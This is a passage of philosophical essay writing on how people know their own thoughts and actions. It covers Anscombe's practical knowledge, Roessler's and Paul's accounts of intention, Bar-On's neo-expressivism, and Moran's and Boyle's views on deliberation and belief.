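People often know what they are doing, and what they will do next, because they intend to do it. Elizabeth Anscombe, an Oxford philosopher a generation younger than Ryle, made this knowledge central to her book *Intention* (1957). The philosopher Sarah Paul illustrates the idea in an interview with Marshall, *How far do you have to go before it's a crime*. Someone who is intentionally standing on your foot knows it without looking. If you ask what they think they're doing, and they reply that they hadn't realised it was your foot, or look down and say they now see that they're standing on it, they can't have been doing it intentionally.

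Anscombe called this practical knowledge and held that people have it without observation. In an example from *Alienation or Regress* (Piñeros Glasscock 2020), someone who raises three fingers doesn't find out how many they are raising by looking at their hand. Someone who is going for a walk after lunch usually doesn't predict this from how they have spent other afternoons, either. At about the same time as Anscombe, Stuart Hampshire drew a similar contrast between knowing what one will do by deciding and knowing it by prediction.

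People can usually also say why they are doing what they are doing. Someone turning a door handle might explain, "I'm opening the door." This answer gives both their intention in turning the handle and a fuller description of what they are doing. Similarly, someone asked why they are adding 68 to 340 can answer, "I'm working out 17 × 24."

People know in this way what they are in the middle of doing, though they may never finish it. Wilkinson (2020), in *The Agentive Role of Inner Speech in Self-Knowledge*, borrows an example from Kevin Falvey in which a man turns down a walk, explaining, "I'm making bread." This is true even though he is on the sofa with a newspaper, waiting for the dough to rise, and it would still be true if the oven then broke down.

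In an example from Donald Davidson, a person presses hard on a page to make ten carbon copies. They may have no confidence that the tenth is legible, but if they are making ten legible copies, they are doing it intentionally. Shepherd and Carter (2022) note that this case has persuaded a number of philosophers that people can do something intentionally without knowing it, and they add a new case of their own. But the copier presumably knows that they are writing and trying to make copies. An ability-based account of the multiplier's knowledge requires only this kind of knowledge, since Ryle too expected people to know what they were attempting, but not necessarily whether it had worked.

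### Agents and onlookers

Ryle thought that someone who follows an argument closely is alive to it in almost the same way as the person giving it. Anscombe's work suggests that the two differ in more than degree. Another of Falvey's examples, which Wilkinson adapts, shows why. A woman watches her neighbour through a telescope as he puts the kettle on and spoons tea into the pot from a tin marked "Darjeeling". She concludes that he is making Darjeeling, but he means to make Irish Breakfast and has absent-mindedly picked up the wrong tin.

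When the woman finds that her belief doesn't match what is happening in the kitchen, she changes the belief. When the man notices the tin, he can put the tea back or decide that Darjeeling will do, but he doesn't conclude that he was making Darjeeling all along. She has to find out whether he has changed his mind, perhaps by hearing him say so, whereas he decides whether to change it.

Wilkinson adds that the agent is engaged in the task in a way that the onlooker isn't. If each were asked what they were doing, the woman might say that she is watching her neighbour make tea, but he would say that he is making tea, not that he is watching himself make it.

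A defender of Ryle could reply that the man simply has more information. Wilkinson accepts that an onlooker might have a great deal of information, including everything the man has said to himself, but insists that she still couldn't make his decisions for him. That seems right, but settling what happens isn't enough for knowing what happens. Someone who turns a thermostat in the dark settles how warm the room will be without knowing how warm it will be. To know, they would need to have chosen a temperature and turned the dial to it. So an account of practical knowledge has to address how people come to intend what they do, as Roessler's does.

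### Thinking as intentional action

Roessler combines Ryle's remarks about being alive to a task with Anscombe's and Hampshire's work on practical knowledge, and applies the result to thinking. He wants to think of people as the speakers of their inner speech rather than its hearers. His argument, as Bar-On and Ochs present it, goes roughly as follows.

1. People who think in words do something with those words, such as asserting, asking or guessing.
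2. The intention with which they produce the words makes the episode an assertion or a guess, and so a case of thinking, instead of a mere string of words.
3. So when people think in words, they are acting intentionally.
4. People have practical knowledge of what they are intentionally doing.
5. So people who think in words have practical knowledge of what they are thinking.

The second step relies on a distinction between inner speech acts and mere acts of inner speech. Silently reciting a war poem is a mere act of inner speech. Wilkinson adds the examples of quoting someone and repeating an address to remember it. People can do these things whether or not they believe the words, whereas sincere assertion requires belief.

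This gives Roessler an answer to the case in which the multiplier silently says "four seventeens are sixty-eight" as part of the sum and then says it again to check the result. On his account, the multiplier knows which is which because they intended to get the product the first time and to check it the second. If the words later run through their head unbidden on the bus, they have no such intention, and Roessler needs to say more about how they know what is going on.

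Wilkinson also offers evidence that inner speech is something people do. Studies since the early 1930s have found activity in the muscles of the face and throat during inner speech. More recent brain-imaging studies have found a difference between speaking silently, which begins with activity in areas involved in producing speech, and imagining hearing someone speak, which seems to draw on memory. These findings support the first step, but they don't show whether Roessler or Carruthers is right, because Carruthers can agree that people produce their inner speech and still hold that they have to interpret it.

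According to Roessler, the ability that explains this knowledge "is that of reasoning practically and in that way acquiring intentions", where reasoning practically means reasoning about what to do. Suppose the multiplier wants the product of 17 and 24, sees that it would be easier to multiply by 20 and by 4 separately, and sets out to multiply by 20 first. They now have an intention, and they can say what they are doing and why without needing a further ability to detect what they are doing.

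Roessler's *The Epistemic Role of Intentions* (2013) examines the more general idea, which David Velleman finds in everyday psychology, that people can know what they will do without evidence because they intend to do it. Roessler argues that understanding this idea requires seeing how working out the means to an end gives someone a warranted claim to know what they will do. For example, someone who reads a thermostat's dial and sets it to 20 degrees because they want the room at that temperature can claim to know that they are heating it to 20 degrees. But if they had good evidence that the boiler was broken, they couldn't know this just by intending to heat the room.

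Roessler's account also helps with Jorba's puzzle about how people can intend to tell themselves what they think without already knowing it. Roessler replies that people normally just say what they think, without first identifying a view and working out how to express it, much as they raise an arm without planning which muscles to flex. Wilkinson makes the related point that someone who asserts something intends to say how things are, not to express a belief. Young children make assertions before they have the concept of belief. So the person multiplying 17 by 4 needs only to intend to say what the product is, and doesn't have to know beforehand that they believe it is 68.

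Another difficulty is that practical reasoning is itself thinking, and people often do it in words. If every inner speech act required an intention reached by practical reasoning, that reasoning would require further inner speech acts, and nobody could begin. Frankfort avoids a regress of this kind by allowing some intentions to form spontaneously. He also argues that a single intention can govern a whole episode of reasoning. People deliberate by making silent remarks, but they do nothing else in order to make the remarks, and they don't need a separate intention for each one.

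Roessler could accept this, and it is plausible anyway. Someone walking to a shop doesn't form an intention for every step. But the walker may not know which foot is in front, and someone multiplying 17 by 24 doesn't know that they are now on the fours just by intending to find the product. To know that, they need to keep their place in the calculation, as Ryle said.

### Reaching a conclusion

People can intend to find out what 79 × 45 is, but they can't sensibly intend to conclude that it is 3,555, because they would already need to have the answer. Roessler, who gives this example, calls such an intention "rather blatantly irrational". The same is true of intending to realise or discover that something is so. This is a serious problem for his account, because conclusions are among the most important things people can report about their reasoning.

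A single event can be intentional under one description and not under another. Someone who intentionally opens a door may, by the same action, let the cat out without meaning to. Bar-On and Ochs explain Roessler's problem in a similar way. Saying that the product is 3,555 and concluding that it is may be the same event, but the event is intentional only when described as saying. Calling it a conclusion implies beliefs and processes that go well beyond what it takes to say the words, and the person doesn't produce these by intending to.

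Roessler answers that some knowledge is grounded in practical knowledge without itself being practical. The person doing the multiplication has practical knowledge that they are asserting that the product is 3,555. They also appreciate that this assertion comes at the end of a process suited to finding the product. Together, these entitle them to describe what they have done as reaching a conclusion. If they had said "3,555" at the start as a wild guess, they would not have been entitled to describe it that way.

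Bar-On and Ochs object that this account reintroduces inference. To work out what they are thinking from what they are saying, a person has to use background knowledge, memory and their recognition of how the reasoning has gone. Most knowledge of one's own thoughts would then rest on inference, even though it doesn't seem to, and this fits badly with Roessler's rejection of the Epistemic Basis Requirement. They accept that the account still doesn't make people mere spectators of their thoughts, since the inference starts from knowledge that only the agent can have.

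The objection seems to understate what people know without inference on Roessler's account. Bar-On and Ochs write that, on his account, people know without inference only that they are saying something in inner speech, and must infer which inner speech act they are performing. But in a passage that Frankfort quotes, Roessler describes the agent as acting under the intention "to say, and to assert, that p". If the multiplier already knows that they are asserting that the product is 408, they still need to know only that they reached this answer by reasoning and that the reasoning is finished.

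Someone doing a sum may not need to infer which number is their conclusion either. If their last step is to add 68 to 340, they must know that it is the last step, or they wouldn't know to stop. So when they get 408, they don't have to look for evidence that it is their conclusion.

This reply works less well for reasoning that has no fixed last step. A person wondering whether to take a job might silently say, "I'll turn it down", without knowing whether they have made up their mind or are only seeing how it sounds. They might find out only when they notice that they have stopped thinking about it or have gone back to comparing the salaries. Bar-On and Ochs are right that something like inference is involved here. But people in this position are often unsure what they have concluded, so it isn't obviously a fault in the account if it implies that they lack immediate knowledge of their conclusion.

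The description the person uses also matters. If they make a mistake and get 398, they can truly say that they have concluded that the product is 398, but not that they have discovered it. To know that they have discovered that the product is 408, they need arithmetic as well as knowledge of their own intentions, because they must know that the product is 408.

Frankfort develops Roessler's account differently, treating practical knowledge as knowledge of how to do something. He argues that people exercise their knowledge of how to think both in the steps toward an answer and in arriving at it. This may explain why they get the right answer, but it doesn't explain how they know what they are doing. Anscombe's practical knowledge is knowledge of what one is doing at the time, and someone can have the skill without it. Ryle's crossword solver, for example, knows how to solve anagrams but solves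 one without being aware of doing so.

### Whether the account is circular

Bar-On and Ochs's other objection concerns practical knowledge. They think people know without inference what they are doing at least partly because they know without inference what they intend. But intentions are states of mind, like hopes and thoughts, so knowing one's intentions is self-knowledge. If Roessler explains how people know their thoughts by assuming that they know their intentions, he assumes much of what he set out to explain. He could explain separately how people know their intentions, but then he would have to justify having two accounts of self-knowledge.

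This objection assumes that people's knowledge of what they intend comes before their knowledge of what they are doing. Wilkinson reverses this order and says that someone who knows that they are doing something thereby knows that they intend to do it. In any case, Roessler's explanation appeals to the intention, not to the person's knowledge of it. Similarly, people need open eyes to see, but they don't find out what is in front of them by first learning that their eyes are open.

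Barry Stroud defends a similar position in *Doing something intentionally and knowing that you are doing it* (2013). He argues that agents don't base this knowledge on any experience, or on any state they are aware of while they act. Roessler takes up his suggestion that people know what they are intentionally doing because they have the intention, although this doesn't tell us how they know. This view can explain why the multiplier is in a position to say "I'm doing the fours" even though they have no answer to "How do you know?"

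This is a good reply to the charge of circularity. It is less satisfactory as an explanation, because it leaves open why intentions bring this sort of knowledge with them when many other states of mind don't. People can be jealous for months without being able to say so. Stroud traces agents' knowledge to a capacity for self-ascription and self-knowledge, which he thinks anyone with intentional attitudes must have. If he is right, it is no accident that agents can say what they are doing. But he begins with a capacity for self-knowledge, so Bar-On and Ochs could say that the intention still explains little.

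Stroud's requirement is also demanding. Dogs seem to fetch sticks intentionally, and toddlers hide toys on purpose, but neither can say what they intend. Stroud can exclude them by restricting his claim to competent agents, but that makes it harder to argue that intending anything requires this capacity.

Even competent adults may be ignorant of some of their intentions. Ryle's whistler may not know that he is whistling to look calm. If he does intend to look calm, having an intention doesn't guarantee that a person knows it. Roessler's emphasis on practical reasoning helps explain this. The multiplier chose to split the sum because it would be easier, and can say so. The whistler probably never worked out that whistling would make him look calm, or can't admit to himself that he did. So it seems that practical knowledge covers what people do for reasons they recognise as their own, and that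 they have to discover their hidden motives in other ways, as Ryle thought.

Bar-On and Ochs note that Roessler leaves open whether we can make sense of practical knowledge through intention without explaining how the agent knows. So his account shows that someone who accepts practical knowledge of bodily actions can extend it to much of thinking. Anyone who doubts that people have such knowledge of making tea has no reason to accept it for doing sums.

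### Paul's inference from intention

Sarah Paul accepts that people usually know what they are doing without observing it, but she thinks they infer it from their intentions. Some followers of Anscombe hold that intending to do something already involves knowing or believing that one is doing it or will do it. Paul replies, in her interview with Marshall, that if you intend to give up smoking, you may not know whether you will manage it, or even whether you have begun. She thinks your commitment is practical instead, in that it would be irrational not to try, or to form other intentions that you knew conflicted with quitting.

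If intentions don't contain knowledge, people need some way to get from their intentions to knowledge. Piñeros Glasscock sets out the inference that Paul proposed in 2009. Applied to the multiplier, the inference is as follows.

1. I intend to multiply 17 by 24.
2. If I intend to multiply 17 by 24, then in these circumstances I am doing so.
3. So I am multiplying 17 by 24.

The second premise depends on what people know about their abilities, their circumstances and how reliably they have done what they intended in the past. Many descriptions apply to an action largely because the agent intends them to, which also supports the premise. For example, staring at a wall counts as working out 17 × 24 mainly because the person is trying to work it out, so the inference is very unlikely to go wrong in this case.

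People don't notice themselves reasoning in this way, but Paul thinks the inference is quick and unconscious. She finds support in cases where it doesn't happen. For example, a driver on autopilot intends to take the usual route home but has no beliefs about turning right or signalling. Kieran Setiya objects that nobody can do something intentionally without believing that they are doing it, whereas people can always fail to draw an inference. Paul denies that acting intentionally requires this belief, and the driver example seems to support her. A follower of Anscombe could say that the driver still knows he is driving home, but this doesn't explain why he doesn't also know that he is turning right or signalling.

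Paul's account is source-based. The source is a person's awareness of their intention, from which they infer what they are doing. Nobody could do a sum intentionally without intending to do it, but in principle a person could do it without this awareness or the inference.

The account also requires people to know what they intend. Paul doesn't think they can learn this by considering what they have most reason to do, because several options may be equally good, and people sometimes intend to do things they know they shouldn't. She thinks people can ascribe an intention to themselves because they have consciously decided to do something. She adds that this involves interpretation, much as understanding other people does. Inner speech and images are strong evidence for the person who has them, but they would mean much less to anyone else who could somehow observe them.

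Paul has also raised a problem for those who take an agent's practical knowledge to make their action what it is. Someone who decides to walk to work in the rain knows, without observing themselves, both that they will walk to work and that they will get soaked, but they don't intend to get soaked. So what people know in this way goes beyond what they intend. A follower of Anscombe can answer that the walker knows about the soaking partly because they have seen the rain, but then the two kinds of knowledge are harder to separate than they first appear.

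Piñeros Glasscock objects to Paul with a dilemma about the second premise. When we infer that a room will warm up because the fire is burning, we rely on a process that will continue unless someone interferes. A walk after lunch, by contrast, won't happen unless the person takes it. If they believe that they will take it only because they generally do what they intend, they regard something that is up to them as already settled, like an addict who predicts that they will smoke a cigarette today. If they instead believe it because they believe that they will carry out their intention, they already have a belief about what they will do. Paul has to explain that belief by a further inference with a similar premise, which starts a regress.

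Piñeros Glasscock illustrates the first half of the dilemma with the example of Moria, who often forgets her plans and so writes them down as soon as she makes them. She treats her notes as absolute commands. If she reads that she is going to the gym after lunch, she will go, even if someone offers her a million dollars to stay at home. When someone asks what she is going to do, she reads her notes and infers the answer from the fact that she always obeys them. She knows that she will go to the gym in the way a spectator might. According to Piñeros Glasscock, Paul's account gives no reason to think ordinary people are any different, since they also consult calendars to remind themselves what they have decided.

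Paul has suggested that people can take for granted that they won't change their minds, just as they take for granted that there will be enough oxygen to keep a fire burning. Piñeros Glasscock replies that people who know they could change their minds aren't entitled to assume they won't. This seems too strict, because someone who arranges to meet a friend during their walk relies on not changing their mind and still regards the walk as up to them. Moria is odd because she won't reconsider her plans, and she would be just as odd if she remembered them without the notes.

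Paul's account has a more serious problem with thinking that is already under way. The multiplier spends perhaps a second on the fours. To infer that they are doing the fours, they have to know that they now intend to do the fours, and not the twenties or the addition. But their intention changes as they finish each step, so they have to keep track of where they are in the sum to know what they currently intend. The inference may explain how they form a belief about themselves, but it relies on their knowing their place in the sum, which is what Ryle was trying to explain.

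Another way to resist Paul is to deny that intending and doing are distinct enough for anyone to infer one from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Thompson's view that to intend something is already to be in progress towards doing it, however slight the progress. Paul thinks the criminal law shows otherwise. Someone who buys a ski mask for a bank robbery intends to rob the bank, but isn't robbing it until later, perhaps when they walk in wearing the mask. She seems right about plans, since deciding to do a sum after lunch isn't doing it. But once the multiplier is working on the fours, it is hard to find an intention to do them that is separate from working on them.

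### How much of thinking is intentional

The more of their thinking people do intentionally, the more of their self-knowledge practical knowledge could explain. Matthew Soteriou (*The Mind's Construction*, 2013) argues that some mental acts are not intentional actions. Bar-On and Ochs cite him to support the view that people can do something in thought without a conscious intention or further purpose. On this view, judging that 17 × 4 is 68 can be something a person does even if they didn't set out to make that judgement. This avoids the absurdity of intending to reach a particular conclusion, but it means that people's knowledge of what they are intentionally doing can't by itself explain how they know their judgements.

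Frankfort takes the opposite view, that reasoning is intentional throughout. He is replying to Keith Frankish, who thinks people intentionally ask themselves questions but the answers come to them. Frankfort argues that producing an answer is also part of carrying out the intention to settle the question. He thinks answers feel more passive because reasoning is a kind of exploration.

But someone who searches a drawer for their keys and finds them under the stamps didn't intend to find them there. They know they are looking for their keys because that is what they mean to do, but they have to see where the keys are. Similarly, the intention to work out 17 × 4 can explain how someone knows they are answering that question, but not how they know their answer is 68, because the intention didn't include the number. If they know this through an intention, it must be one they form in giving the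 answer.

Frankfort tries to close this gap with an account of decisions. In his example, someone wonders when to leave for a meeting, considers how long the journey will take, and silently says, "10.30." Frankfort argues that they had not decided on 10.30 before they said this. They may have had the time in mind, and they certainly intended to make a decision, but they made it by saying the words. If so, Carruthers is wrong to treat the words as evidence of a hidden decision, and the person doesn't have to infer the decision from them.

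However, people can say the same words without deciding. Carruthers's smoker says, "I'll stop smoking," and carries on smoking. Frankfort can reply that the smoker hasn't said it with the force of a commitment, but then that force has to come from something other than the words. Frankfort draws on Bart Geurts's proposal that people talk to themselves to strengthen their commitments. Jorba reports the criticism that such a commitment seems to depend on a more basic mental event. If the same is true of decisions, then to know what they have decided, people need to know about this event as well as what they are saying.

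Wilkinson distinguishes assertions from beliefs. He imagines tasting a soup and saying that it needs more salt when he means pepper. If he doesn't notice the slip, he will assume that he said "pepper". So what people think they have said seems to depend more on what they meant to say than on what they heard, which is awkward for the view that people learn what they have said by listening to themselves. But the example also shows that speakers can be wrong about their own words, since a friend who heard "salt" would know what he said better than he did.

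People can know that they are asserting something without knowing that they believe it, since assertions can be insincere or mistaken. Wilkinson argues that the social function of assertions is to reveal beliefs, and he borrows from Dorit Bar-On the idea that a sincere and well-chosen assertion itself shows that the speaker knows what they believe. Interpretation has a lesser role in his account, as a way of checking whether people have said what they meant. He argues that this self-knowledge counts as knowledge, though it rests on no evidence, because people are generally good at it.

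Wilkinson sees no self-ignorance in a person who makes such an assertion and never interprets it. But the young children he mentions can sincerely assert that the cat is outside before they have the concept of belief. They show what they believe, but it would be strange to say they know that they believe it. So an adult who knows what they believe must have more than the ability to make sincere assertions.

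## Speaking one's mind and making up one's mind

A young child who says "The cat's outside" shows what they believe. An adult can also say "I think the cat's outside", and nobody would normally ask how they know they think so. Ryle noticed much the same about moods and wants, and explained this by what people are doing when they mention their moods and wants.

If someone says "I feel depressed", we may suspect them of shamming, but we don't accuse them of careless observation. The alert tone of a doctor giving a diagnosis would sound odd here, although it would suit "I was feeling depressed" or "He feels depressed". Ryle explains this by saying that depressed people are in the mood to say such things, and he calls the remark "a piece of conversational moping". A man can groan "I feel bored" without first discovering that he is bored, just as he can yawn without first discovering that he is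 sleepy. So people don't need a source to make an avowal, although they may learn something by overhearing it.

Ryle doubted that avowals express a special kind of knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought their protection from challenge doesn't show that they do. A man who isn't a quack isn't necessarily a good doctor, because he may not be a doctor at all. But Ryle also allowed that "I am in pain" can be a description as well as a complaint. The multiplier's "I'm doing the fours" seems to be mainly a description. The friend learns from it how far the sum has got, and it would be false if the multiplier were still on the twenties.

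### Voicing a desire and describing it

Simple expressivism, which philosophers often attribute to Wittgenstein, holds that avowals merely replace natural expressions such as crying, and so are neither true nor false. Byrne argues against this view in *Review Essay of Dorit Bar-On’s Speaking My Mind*. "If I'm feeling sick then I'm trying to disguise it" makes sense, but it wouldn't if "I'm feeling sick" meant no more than "Yuk!" The view also implies that people can't state that they are in pain by saying "I am in pain", and would have to talk about themselves in the third person instead.

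In *Speaking My Mind* (2004), Bar-On keeps the comparison with crying but accepts that avowals are true or false. Her view, neo-expressivism, distinguishes the act of speaking, which can voice a state of mind, from the sentence spoken, whose meaning makes it true or false. Bar-On and Ochs illustrate this with "I would love a cup of tea", "A cup of tea would be nice" and "Oh for some tea!" Only the first sentence is about the speaker's mind, but someone who utters any of them is typically voicing the same desire. If a friend says "DB would like a cup of tea", the friend is voicing a belief about Bar-On, not a desire for tea.

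When Bar-On says "I want tea", she voices a desire, and what she says is true only if she has that desire. Sentences like this can also serve as reports. Someone who says "I am upset at my mother" at the end of a therapy session may be drawing a conclusion from what came up during it, and then it is reasonable to ask how they know.

Bar-On uses this distinction to explain why we normally presume avowals are true. Suppose a child, Jenny, cries, "I really want the teddy!" If we take her to be voicing her desire, we already take her to have it, and so take what she says to be true. We can still be wrong, because a dental patient may say "Ow!" at the touch of a frightening but harmless instrument, and so express pain without being in pain.

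### Six requirements

Bar-On and Ochs suggest that people can speak their minds silently in the same way. On this view, inner speech is something people do, but they need no further purpose or conscious intention in doing it, and they don't have to wait for the words to learn what they want. Bar-On and Ochs complain that Carruthers misreads neo-expressivism by assuming it treats such utterances as evidence.

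They arrive at this suggestion through their criticisms of Byrne and Roessler, from which they draw six requirements for an account of how inner speech contributes to self-knowledge.

| Requirement | Byrne's rule THINK | Roessler's practical knowledge | Neo-expressivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-knowledge is a real achievement, and doesn't come free because the belief makes itself true | Fails if the rule verifies itself | No objection | Still to be explained |
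| 2. It doesn't rest on observation, inference or anything else | Fails if the rule is an inference | Fails, because people infer what they have concluded | Meets it |
| 3. People have it because the thoughts are their own | Fails if the rule verifies itself, and is doubtful otherwise | No objection | Meets it |
| 4. People are the speakers of their inner speech, not its audience | Fails | No objection | Meets it |
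| 5. They know more than that they are saying something | No objection | Fails | Meets it |
| 6. The explanation doesn't assume that they already know their intentions | No objection | Fails | Meets it |

Bar-On and Ochs count four failures against Byrne, but no version of his rule fails both of the first two requirements, because a self-verifying rule can't also be an inference that might go wrong. Roessler can also dispute the last two failures, because he thinks people know that they are asserting something, and he appeals to their intentions rather than to their knowledge of those intentions. Bar-On and Ochs don't score Carruthers or Paul, who would both fail the second requirement because they think people infer what they are thinking or doing. Carruthers would also fail the fourth requirement, and Paul the sixth.

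These results shouldn't worry a source-based theorist much, because the second requirement denies that self-knowledge has a source. The comparison is more useful for choosing among accounts that already reject the Epistemic Basis Requirement. It is difficult for these accounts to meet the first two requirements together, since self-knowledge must then be an achievement even though it has no epistemic basis. This is possible, as when someone stays upright on a bicycle without relying on evidence. But the cyclist does so by exercising an ability, and we would need to know which ability makes people right about their own minds.

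### Security and knowledge

Bar-On and Ochs accept that they haven't yet explained this. They want people's knowledge of their own thoughts to come from the way their words express those thoughts, not from an especially reliable way of forming beliefs about them. In 2018 they left the explanation to a paper they were still writing.

Byrne had made a similar complaint about Bar-On's book, that explaining why we assume people know their own minds doesn't show how they know them. Bar-On explains why people presume avowals to be true and seldom challenge them, and then argues that this explanation is compatible with several views on which avowals convey knowledge.

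Byrne doubts that Bar-On has explained even the assumption. If Jenny is voicing her desire for the teddy, it follows trivially that she has the desire, so our presumption that she is voicing it needs explaining as much as our presumption that she has it. A birdwatcher can likewise voice what she sees by saying "I see a red cardinal", but we don't strongly presume that an overconfident birdwatcher is right. Bar-On denies that seeing a cardinal is a state of mind, because it depends on the bird. That separates the two cases, but it doesn't explain why people are so often right about their own states of mind, since their blood pressure also depends only on them and they are no authority on it.

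Bar-On also points out that a thirsty person would hardly think, "I am feeling something, but is it thirst?", but someone resting an arm on a chair could sensibly wonder whether the thing under their arm was a chair. She takes this to show that avowals are immune to a certain kind of error, because they don't rest on separate evidence about what sort of state the person is in. Byrne replies that a belief can be immune in this way and still be worthless. If he believed, for no reason at all, that the philosopher Saul Kripke lectured at Harvard last year, his belief would be immune in Bar-On's sense but no better than a guess.

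Her later work partly answers this question. Bar-On (2019), in *Neo-Expressivism*, suggests that "I hope we'll get some rain today" and "Oh for some rain today!" can voice the same hope, but that arguably only the first also voices a belief about oneself. According to *Why Do We Need an Expressivist Account of Self-Knowledge* (2026), she holds that this belief is knowledge because it is grounded in the state it is about. So Jenny's desire would both move her to speak and entitle her to believe what she says. This would explain how Jenny can know what she wants without evidence. But people also have desires that they can't voice or recognise, and we would still need to know why those desires don't ground knowledge in the same way.

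In *Expression and Self-Knowledge* (Bar-On and Wright 2023), Bar-On answers the charge that neo-expressivism has no adequate theory of how people know their own minds, and Crispin Wright raises new objections and defends a pluralist alternative.

The 2026 paper raises a different objection, about states that people keep to themselves. A stoical spy who hides her pain knows that she is in pain. Bar-On answers that the spy can express it silently, in thought. The paper objects that silent words may not be expressions at all, and that the spy would first have to know about those words, which threatens a regress. The charge of regress seems mistaken, because Bar-On denies that people learn about their states from their words. But it is fair to ask what the spy knows before she has said anything, even to herself.

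The paper proposes that she knows of her pain through awareness of her disposition to express it. This is close to Ryle's idea that the multiplier is ready to say "I'm doing the fours" without having said it. But people can be disposed to blush or snap at a colleague without realising it, so the proposal needs to explain why they are aware of some dispositions and not others. To explain this, the paper appeals to Anscombe's view that people are generally aware of what they do voluntarily.

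### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) starts from deliberation instead of speech. Suppose you want to know whether you believe a bridge is safe, and you consider the bridge. Byrne thinks you infer what you believe from your conclusion about the bridge. Moran thinks you make up your mind in reaching that conclusion, so you don't then have to find out what you believe. Gwynne (2020) says Moran and Matthew Boyle both connect people's entitlement to such knowledge with their rational agency.

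Moran contrasts this with a patient who accepts her analyst's word that she feels betrayed by someone, although she finds no betrayal when she considers how that person has behaved. She may be right and have good evidence, but she knows her own attitude only as she might know someone else's.

Moran can explain well how people know the beliefs they form on the spot. When they deliberate, they understand that they are settling what to believe, unlike someone who turns a thermostat in the dark and can't see what temperature they have set. The explanation works less well if a friend wants to know what you have believed about the bridge all week, because thinking about it afresh might change your mind. The University of Barcelona's *Self-Expression, Self-Knowledge, and Authenticity* (2017), the abstract of a talk, raises a similar difficulty for Bar-On. With some avowals, it is unclear whether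 speakers are voicing an attitude they already had or committing themselves to a new one.

### Knowledge implicit in judgement

Boyle avoids this difficulty by holding that knowledge of a belief is implicit in having it. In *Transparent Self-Knowledge* (2011), he defends a reflective approach, which he contrasts with an inferential approach like Byrne's. Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, examines the version of this reflective approach in Boyle's *Transparency and Reflection* (2024).

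Roessler imagines an expert on international affairs who thinks there will soon be a third world war. When someone asks how she knows she believes this, she replies that people's judgements usually express their beliefs, so her own judgement is good evidence of what she believes. Boyle writes that if he received such a report, he would "demand to speak to the believer herself" and not just to her biographer. He thinks any account on which people find out what they believe turns them into their own biographers.

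According to Boyle, the beliefs of rational beings are answers to questions they can consider. When the person multiplying judges that 17 × 4 is 68, they treat the question as closed, and in doing so they are implicitly aware of believing that it is 68. They needn't be thinking about themselves, or even have the concept of belief. If they later reflect, they put into words something they were already aware of.

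Roessler agrees with much of this, but he sees a dilemma. If people can have the implicit awareness without the concept of belief, it is hard to see how that awareness could be knowledge that they believe something. But if it isn't such knowledge, the awareness seems to be a basis for acquiring it. The expert could then answer "How do you know?" by citing her implicit awareness, which is the kind of answer Boyle wanted to rule out.

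Roessler therefore sketches a more modest version, using an example adapted from Sartre. Someone is fiddling with cigarettes and, when asked why, says at once, "I am counting my cigarettes." They may not have been thinking about themselves, but it is natural to say that they already knew what they were doing. Roessler suggests that this implicit awareness consists in being able to say what they are doing without observing themselves, so long as nothing disables that ability. They already have the concepts they need to say it, because they intend to count the cigarettes. This is very close to Ryle's view, since counting is a serial operation.

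Counting the cigarettes is an easy case for Moran's account because it is an intentional action. The account is harder to extend to episodes of thinking. It can explain how the multiplier knows that they take 17 × 4 to be 68, and how they know that they will check the 340 next, since deciding to check it is another way of making up their mind. But they can't determine which step they have already reached by deliberating or by considering the numbers. People also don't make up their minds to have a jingle running through their heads.

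Boyle's account extends further because judging is an episode. If someone multiplying 17 by 24 is aware of settling each question as they answer it, then after working out 17 × 20 they are aware that it is settled and that 17 × 4 is still open. This awareness is a large part of keeping their place in the sum. The account's implications are less clear for a daydream in which the person isn't trying to answer anything.

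### Actual reasoners

Quassim Cassam argues in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014) that accounts like Moran's fit an idealised reasoner, whom he calls *homo philosophicus*, better than they fit human beings. People often keep believing something after learning that their evidence for it was worthless. If they tried to find out what they believed by asking what they had reason to believe, they would get the wrong answer. Cassam also points out that working out what one ought to believe is often harder than saying what one does believe, so it would be strange to answer the easier question by way of the harder one. He thinks people learn about their attitudes largely by inferring them from evidence, and Bar-On and Ochs class him with those who revived Ryle's talk of overhearing oneself.

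Moran's account doesn't require people to reason well. A gambler can conclude from a run of black that red is due, and be right that he believes it. Boyle can likewise say that a rational being is one that can consider questions, however badly it answers them. Cassam's objection is much stronger when people's considered view differs from the belief that continues to guide them. A passenger may conclude that the plane is safe and still behave as if it weren't. If she says she believes it is safe, she reports her conclusion correctly but may be wrong about her standing belief. Moran has to allow that deliberation is a guide to people's beliefs only when it controls those beliefs.

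The objection matters less for an episode of thinking. If the multiplier mistakenly concludes that 17 × 4 is 58, they have still judged that it is 58, and they can know that they made this judgment even if they go back to believing it is 68 a moment later.

### Between source and ability

Moran's account of how people know their own conclusions and decisions is ability-based, because he holds that they know them through the same ability they use to reach them. Boyle's account is also ability-based, even if Roessler is right that implicit awareness would be a basis for explicit knowledge. Someone multiplying could do the sum without a source, but on Boyle's view nobody can make a judgement without this awareness, so it isn't a source.

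Bar-On's account is harder to place because, although she rejects the demand for a source, she relies on the ability to voice one's state of mind, which often differs from the ability to be in that state. A baby can want milk without being able to say so. When people think in words, the two abilities may coincide. If the multiplier silently says "That's the twenties done", they may be thinking it and voicing it in one act. But when they work without words, they are only in a position to voice what they are thinking, and neo-expressivism then has to rely on something like the readiness that Ryle described.

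## Sudden, wordless and inserted thoughts

Readiness best explains how people know about thinking that goes as they expect. Someone halfway through multiplying 17 by 24 can say what the next step is and doesn't wonder whose calculation it is. But some thoughts take people by surprise, others seem to come without words, and some psychiatric patients report having someone else's thoughts.

### Thoughts that come suddenly

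Someone telling a story about their landlord might surprise themselves with an impromptu joke. A source-based theorist can say that they learn what the joke is by hearing themselves make it. An ability-based theorist has to say that they knew they were telling the story but weren't ready for the joke, and so didn't know what was coming. That answer is tolerable if such cases are rare.

In "Mental Ballistics" (2003), Galen Strawson argues that most thoughts simply arrive. People can set themselves a question and bring their attention back when it drifts, but they have to wait and see what comes to mind. They can't deliberately produce a particular thought, because to aim at it they would need to have its content in mind already. So, on his view, action in thinking is limited to preparing for thoughts and encouraging them.

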